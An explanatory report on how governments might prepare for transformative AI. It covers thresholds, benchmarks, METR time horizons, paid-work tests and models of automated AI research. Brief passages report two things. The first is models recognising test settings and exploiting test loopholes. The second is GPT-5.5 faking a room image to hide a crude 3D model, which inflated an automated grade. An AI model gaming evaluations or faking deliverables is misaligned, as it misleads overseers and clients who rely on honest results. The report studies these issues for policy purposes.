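# Government preparedness for transformative AI and the capability thresholds that would signal its arrival

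## What transformative AI means and why governments look for a threshold

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effects and implies nothing about how the AI works or whether it resembles a human mind. Researchers and grant-makers used the term first, and at least one government body now uses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing, calls it plausible that progress in the coming years will lead to human-level or "otherwise transformative" AI.

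A government preparing for transformative AI tries to have measurements, laws, public bodies and emergency plans in place before the effects arrive. Because nobody knows when that will be, much of the thinking has gone into finding a level of AI capability at which a government should act.

### How large a change "transformative" means

The comparison with the two revolutions comes from a grant-maker's planning. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was preparing the ground for a decision by his organisation, Open Philanthropy, to make the risks of AI a priority, and he wanted a term for the largest effects he could take seriously. His short definition covers any AI that sets off a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer definition,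 which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology, and people later credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is a surveillance system, a weapon or some other technology built on AI, and it becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

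Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. Some later work kept only the part about jobs. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, asked about AI that replaces humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. A share of work looks easier to measure than a revolution, but this version omits cases where AI changes the world through science or weapons while most people keep their jobs.

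Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI underestimated the scale of change it describes, partly because it sounds like the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people were already using, usually for something much smaller. Its staff charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change around any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

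In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought the word "transformative" covered too many things, so they split it into three grades according to how broad and how extreme the change is. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which has lasting effects that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity is an example, since trying to remove it now would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely kill many people.

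| Grade | What changes for good | Historical analogue | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making across industries, practical use of computers through ordinary language |
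| Radically transformative | The same, and so strongly that measures of human progress and well-being change radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks, or much of science |

In this scheme, "transformative" means a change on the scale of electricity, but Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, with the radical cases. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" without a qualifier in Karnofsky's sense.

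Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that narrowly transformative effects might need no technical advance, because wider use of the AI that existed when they wrote could permanently change policing and the power of states. They also leave open the possibility that radical change arrives without any smaller change beforehand to serve as a warning.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Definitions differ in what they count as work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10% of a total score. It deliberately excludes specialised professional know-how. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study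 for the research organisation RAND, ties its definition more closely to the labour market, requiring AI to match or exceed humans at most *economically useful* cognitive work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. (In Washington the word now has a second use, since a presidential order of 29 September 2026 made "super intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in general, with no change in the technologies covered, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains.)

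Transformative AI can exist without AGI or superintelligence. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. A system that could do little else would fail most tests of general ability, but it would still transform the economy if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did.

AGI could also exist without being transformative. A system that matched an educated adult at every mental task, but cost ten times the adult's wage to run, would be too expensive to replace most workers. It would still get the maximum AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues, who acknowledge that the score does not directly predict automation.

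Any superintelligence would also be an AGI, because a system that beats the best humans at nearly everything also matches ordinary ones. Its owners could still keep it in a sealed laboratory for a time and only run tests on it. Karnofsky would regard both cases as unlikely, since he expects that any AGI or superintelligence could probably do most jobs at something like a human's cost.

Whether AGI already exists is in dispute as of December 2026. After the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the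 Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since the 19th century. Elon Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a hands-on review of a new Claude model, calls it "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only work at a computer, which leaves out most jobs.

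### The planning problem

A statute can take years to draft, pass and bring into force, and a new agency needs time to hire people who understand what they are supposed to watch. AI capabilities advance faster. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models released up to October 2025, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. If that rate held, by the time a law that took two years came into force, AI systems could complete tasks eight times as long as those its drafters had in mind. The work that precedes legislation also takes time. Negele and colleagues want the European Commission to order a report on how to prepare for AGI. They ask for the report within six months because AGI may be near, and legislation would come only after it.

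The rate may not hold. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue as it is, or accelerate dramatically. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave its population exposed to serious harm.

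Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on what can be undone. Parliaments can repeal a bad rule but cannot reverse a practically irreversible change, which is a reason to lean towards acting early. That reason may be weaker than it first appears. Early rules become harder to remove once firms and agencies organise themselves around them, and a government that has raised one false alarm will find it harder to get its next warning taken seriously.

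Transformative AI is defined by its impact, so a government that waits to see the transformation will be too late to prepare for it. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay in the future. An official reading that year's economic statistics would have had little reason for alarm. Governments are therefore interested in capability, which testers can observe before the effects spread. They look for a *decisive threshold*, a level of capability beyond which the consequences are large and hard to reverse, so that policy must already be in place.

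### Indicator, threshold and trigger

People debating thresholds often confuse indicators, thresholds and triggers. In a town behind a 5-metre embankment, for example, the *indicator* is the height of the river, read from a gauge. The *threshold* is 5 metres, where the water comes over the top. The *trigger* is a rule the town adopted in advance that the fire chief orders everyone out of the low-lying streets when the gauge reads 3.8 metres. The town set the trigger 1.2 metres below the threshold because evacuation takes six hours and the river can rise 20 centimetres an hour.

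A trigger for AI has the same parts: an indicator value, tied in advance to a named action by a named body. The arithmetic is harsher, because some AI indicators have been growing by doubling. If a government needs a lead time *T* to prepare, and the indicator doubles every *d* months, the trigger has to sit at

trigger = threshold × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

If preparation takes two years and the doubling time is eight months, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the threshold value. If the doubling time fell to four months, it would have to be one sixty-fourth. A trigger that was prudent when officials set it can therefore become far too high within a year or two, even if the threshold stays the same.

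Much public argument about AI lacks an indicator, a threshold, or a trigger. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he claimed that a threshold had been crossed but gave no indicator for checking the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues provide an indicator (their score) and a threshold (100%) but no trigger, so nobody would be required to act if an AI system achieved a perfect score.

The flood comparison makes an AI threshold seem easier to set and monitor than it is. The town's engineers can measure their embankment, but no one has measured where the decisive level of AI capability lies. Testing can also change how an AI model behaves, whereas reading a gauge doesn't change the river. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

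### Four candidates for the decisive threshold

The four main proposed thresholds are general human-level ability, automated AI research, a strategic advantage over other states, and economic displacement. AI need not reach them in that order, and one system might cross several at once.

General human-level ability, or AGI, is the most familiar threshold, and Negele and colleagues build their case for a European plan around it. It is appealing because a system that can do most cognitive work affects nearly everything a government cares about, but its breadth also makes it a blunt measure. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that a total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and be of limited use. They also list dangerous systems that might come before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen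 and AI that can carry out a sophisticated attack on a power grid, so a government that waited for AGI could be too late to prepare for either.

Automated AI research means AI systems that do AI research and development with little or no human labour. Hendrycks and colleagues call the full version "Recursive AI", which runs the whole process alone and produces markedly better AI. The case for treating this threshold as decisive is that once progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers, every other threshold may come sooner, leaving less time for legislation. Automated AI research could arrive before AGI, because a system might be excellent at machine-learning research and poor at much else.

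The concern about strategic advantage is that one state or company could gain a lead large enough to dominate all others. Negele and colleagues expect AGI to affect military capability and the distribution of power, and to intensify coercion between states. Unlike the other thresholds, this one depends on how far behind rivals are. The same model might confer an overwhelming advantage if rivals are two years behind and almost none if they are two weeks behind, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed. The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare suggests that an AI system would not need general abilities to confer such an advantage.

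Economic displacement is the point at which AI can take over, or has taken over, a large share of paid work. This threshold includes Karnofsky's test of half of all jobs or wages, and what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Actual displacement is the easiest of the four to observe, because governments already collect figures on employment and wages, but it is likely to show up late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies as general as electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions have appeared. AI could likewise be able to do a job for years before employers reorganise around it. A finance ministry may still care about this threshold more than any other, because the tax base depends on people actually earning wages.

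## Measuring AI against human ability

General human-level ability can serve as a threshold only if someone can measure how close AI systems are to it. Researchers have graded AI on scales borrowed from the study of human abilities, timed people on tasks and then given AI the same tasks, and combined the results of many separate tests. A useful question for each measure is whether a high score would show that AI can do most remote work, which is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. Remote work needs no robot body, so a general AI system could take it over before most other jobs. It is also close to the economically useful cognitive work that Negele and colleagues use to define AGI.

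### Rating scales

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on performance and generality, much as the car industry grades self-driving, rather than classing each system as AGI or not. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance, as how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality, as the range of tasks on which it reaches a set level of performance. Performance runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, better than every human. Level 4, "virtuoso", means matching at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The copy of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a virtuoso at one narrow task and no general system at that level.

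This scheme has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. The number of settings matters for remote work, because a system that could do every task in accounting and law but none in design would fit neither "narrow" nor "general" well. A bigger problem is that Morris and colleagues did not supply the tests. To rate a system as expert at most remote work, evaluators would first have to test it on most remote work, so the levels alone cannot show a government whether a system can do that work. Google researchers now treat the levels as a first step. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they propose a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, so that testers know what to measure.

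Hendrycks and colleagues choose which abilities to test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Anyone can carry out the assessment by hand and add better tests as they appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored all ten points for reading and writing and all ten for mathematics, but only four for working memory and none for storing long-term memories.

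The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten results. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which having no long-term memory lowers a system's score by only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the arithmetic mean, which lets strong abilities compensate for a missing one. The arithmetic mean puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten results multiplied together) gives it zero, because one of its results is zero.

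When employers hire a graduate with no experience, they infer job performance from general ability. This works because a person who does well on tests of reasoning and memory usually has many other untested abilities and learns the job within months. The inference is weaker for AI systems, whose abilities are far more uneven. Even a score of 100% on such tests would only suggest that AI could learn most remote jobs. A low score isn't very reassuring either, since a model without long-term memory can still finish a project if everything it needs fits into the text it can take in at once.

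The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 after five years of work. Four of the nine scales cover thinking: creativity; problem solving; critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking); and memory, learning and knowledge. Two more cover language and social interaction, and the other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

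Each scale has five levels, rising to full human equivalence. Thirty-two experts wrote the underlying technical report and another 25 reviewed it. The scales produce a profile of nine ratings, which avoids the argument about weights and covers social and physical abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues omit or cover only briefly.

The weakness of this method is that it is slow to reflect progress in AI. *From PISA to AI* describes the first ratings as a beta version that already needed updating to reflect the systems of 2025, and the project's members planned to revise the scales in early 2026. A committee of experts takes months to agree on a rating, and with only five levels, a system can improve a lot without moving up a level.

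For the question about remote work, the OECD project's most useful product is a 2026 paper. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the paper compares the AI ratings with the requirements of different occupations in all nine domains and introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". A labour ministry could use this comparison to see which jobs' requirements AI comes closest to meeting. The OECD (2026) cautions that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change.

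### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate.

The measurement starts with people. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the method in 2025, METR paid people extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, and then gave the same tasks to AI models with no time limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, in which it fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write that curve is

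p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and *b* is 1, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks that take about six minutes. The six-minute figure is only an illustration, because real models have their own values of *b* and a fitted curve is unreliable at its far end. How much the gap between the horizons matters depends on how easily users can check the work. When tests can show whether a program works, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the user can run it again if it fails. A payroll department that can't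 easily spot errors needs a system that almost never makes them.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that people often misread METR's chart. A ten-hour horizon describes only tasks like METR's original ones, which were mostly about software, so it does not mean that the model can do half of all ten-hour tasks in the economy. It also does not mean that the model works for ten hours, since it may finish in minutes.

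The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR revised its suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, the horizon on the revised suite has recently grown about tenfold a year, which means it doubles in under four months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in the spring METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

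That suite could measure only up to 16 hours, and METR regards higher estimates as unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range of the data, and results on a few of the longest tasks can change the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to establish how long they take. People who must stop after eight hours can't finish a month-long task, so testers have to estimate its length.

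On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by having a computer check its answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

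In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. AI that improved at a constant rate would seem to leap ahead while its horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling time that includes those years may reflect the tasks as much as progress in AI.

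In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that measuring AI against human ability overstates what AI can do, because researchers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

 

He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence deserves some caution because employees who trust a model more will probably give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold the measured length down even as the model improved. Still, the data come from actual work, unlike those from METR's original suite.

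### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can rank models only for a limited time, because at first every model scores near zero and later every model scores near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to join many of these short-lived tests into one long series. The index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. Exam boards similarly compare two years' papers using the results of pupils who sat both.

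The index gives each model a score on an arbitrary scale. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The index is good for judging whether progress is speeding up, because it remains useful after models reach the top of any one test. However, no score on the scale marks human-level ability or the point at which AI could do a given share of jobs. The index also reduces each model to a single number, so a model that improved greatly at mathematics and not at all at design could get the same score as one that improved moderately at both.

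### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Some researchers write tests meant to stay difficult for years. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. People can solve every environment, but the best model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for Astra.

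The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings, and says the changes do not target this test in particular. With the foundation's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%. Either score is a very large rise in six months, but an official required to act when a model reaches 80% would need to know which harness to use.

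FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 39.6% for the strongest version of GPT-5.5, and Astra later reached 97.6%. The last two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so part of the rise may come from better questions and answer keys. A government that had adopted Tier 4 as its gauge at launch would have needed a new gauge after 14 months.

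Neither test resembles a job, and an AI can score nearly perfectly on them and still get mediocre results elsewhere. In the same OpenAI tables, Astra scores 40.9% on the company's internal data-science tasks and 50.0% on its design tasks. An AI's high score on a hard test often doesn't carry over to other work. People expect it to because someone who could solve research problems in mathematics would normally manage ordinary data analysis too.

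Contamination is another reason for doubt, because a model's training data may have included the test questions or very similar ones. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But the older test showed a smaller gap between the two models, 21.5 percentage points compared with 33.5 on the newer one.

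### Tests on paid work

Other tests use work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from film editors to compliance officers. Experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional on the same task, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes no GDPval figure. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter report, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 1861 on a variant of the test. That score is an Elo rating, which ranks models against each other as in chess, and does not measure the share of tasks done to a professional standard.

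*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports a test on which AI does far less office work successfully than the 84.9% figure would suggest. The test uses projects that freelancers had completed for payment, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and product design. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. GPT-5.5 met that standard on 6.3% of projects.

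The two tests differ mainly in the work they require. GDPval tasks come with detailed descriptions and need little background knowledge, whereas the freelance briefs leave much unstated, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out. Many of the freelance projects also require operating professional software for 3D models or video, a skill today's AI agents still lack. So GPT-5.5 can be good at writing a well-specified report and bad at redesigning a bathroom from a client's photos. For the question about remote work, the lower figure is probably the better guide to whole projects, and the higher one to the written tasks within a job.

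The lower figure is rising quickly. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Within eight months Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about one project in six, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs lists no result for GPT-6 Astra, so the best current system may well do better. Over the same period, the testers raised the budget from $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5 and added a second AI agent that criticises the work before submission. Some of the rise therefore comes from these changes, and the Center for AI Safety plans to study the effect of cost more closely.

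The Center tried to automate the index's grading because human grading is slow and expensive. Its AI judge, calibrated on older models, ranked the newer ones correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges have trouble using the same software that AI workers do. A government that relied on cheap automated grading could badly overestimate how much work AI can do.

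The Center also tested METR's method on these projects and found that it did not work, because AI success did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The time horizon depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer. That seems to be true of software but not of remote work as a whole.

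Even a very high score on the Remote Labor Index would leave a large part of remote work untested. The index omits projects that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems to become more useful as they make progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but they don't think high scores would imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. A client could hand a freelance project to a stranger with a written brief, whereas much of a salaried job consists of working out what the brief should be. Testing that ability would require giving an AI system a post for several months, alongside colleagues whose requirements change.

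## Detecting when AI research automates itself

AI research may matter more to a government than any other work a person can do entirely through a computer, because AI that could do it would help to build its own successors. Other capabilities might then arrive sooner than anyone had planned for. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. They fear that governments would not have time to adapt, that people would lose the expertise to oversee AI development, and that whoever was ahead could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

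The warning comes partly from people who are automating AI research themselves. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write the paper. In the same month, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers, it often has clear measures of success, and the companies have better data on it than on other jobs. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, training data and code, because a company can use improved software in further research almost at once, while better chips have to be manufactured first.

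Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce at OpenAI alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day, and models produced about 500,000 tokens per run on one set of research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million researchers' worth of work a day, and the range allows generously for error. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may not be true of the first such systems.

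Even a workforce that large might not make progress accelerate. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that it may not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the workforce. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects.

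### The feedback model

Let *A* stand for the level of AI software, for example how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and let *E* stand for research effort. The model is

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much adding research effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas.

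While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Each time the software doubles, its growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^(λ − β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. With β = 0.75, it takes about 1.11 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In general, progress speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

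The speed of the acceleration would depend on the difference between λ and β, which the ratio does not show. The table starts from a first doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take from recent estimates. Its last row uses the averages they derive from published research.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Software improvement before progress is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
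|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | Never happens | Never happens |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 10 billion times | About 5 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 0.76 | About 370 times | About 1.5 years |

At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because computation has physical limits. In the middle row, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, so it might well reach those limits first. An *r* slightly above 1 could therefore produce a long, mild acceleration rather than an explosion.

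The earlier formula for setting a trigger works only if the doubling time stays constant. In the last row, the doubling time shrinks by about a quarter with every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, but the calculation shows that a government needing two years to prepare would have to start before full automation.

### What is known about *r*

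Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields that also drove progress.

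A deeper problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because more computing power was available, in which case the true *r* is lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

Scarce compute for experiments can bring *r* below 1 even if the estimates are right about everything else. Researchers have to test their ideas, and millions of AI researchers would share the same chips. Suppose that research effort is labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*) and that compute is fixed. Effort then grows only as *A*^*a*, and the condition for acceleration becomes *a* × λ/β > 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *a* would have to exceed five sixths. If *a* is 0.7, the effective *r* is 0.84 and each doubling takes about 1.06 times as long as the last.

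Nobody outside the companies knows the right weight. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if a company spends its research money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share held for AI research as a whole, *r* would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated, and only the top of Ho and Whitfill's highest interval reaches that value. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes researchers cannot find ways to use less compute, such as learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

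Progress could also stall after a good start. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help more with some parts of building a model than with others. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double its speed, and the slower parts then limit progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a bigger workforce might not shorten them. The acceleration might also occur only in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, so a government could see startling results there and little change in the wider economy.

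### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

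Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the AL ratings. Claude therefore did much of the measuring in a study of its own work, and two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Nearly two thirds of the work was rated AL3, one step below the headline category, so a grader with a slightly looser interpretation of "close direction" could have reported a much higher headline figure.

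The index measures the share of research work that AI does, which is different from how much AI speeds up research. If AI made 26% of the work take no time and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also speeds up the work at AL3, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that by the company's own measurements it had met the first goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on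 a mistaken approach still adds a workday to this total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but does not show how many researchers they could replace.

Other figures in OpenAI's account show how much people still do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI warns that the pace of progress probably won't increase as fast as such metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

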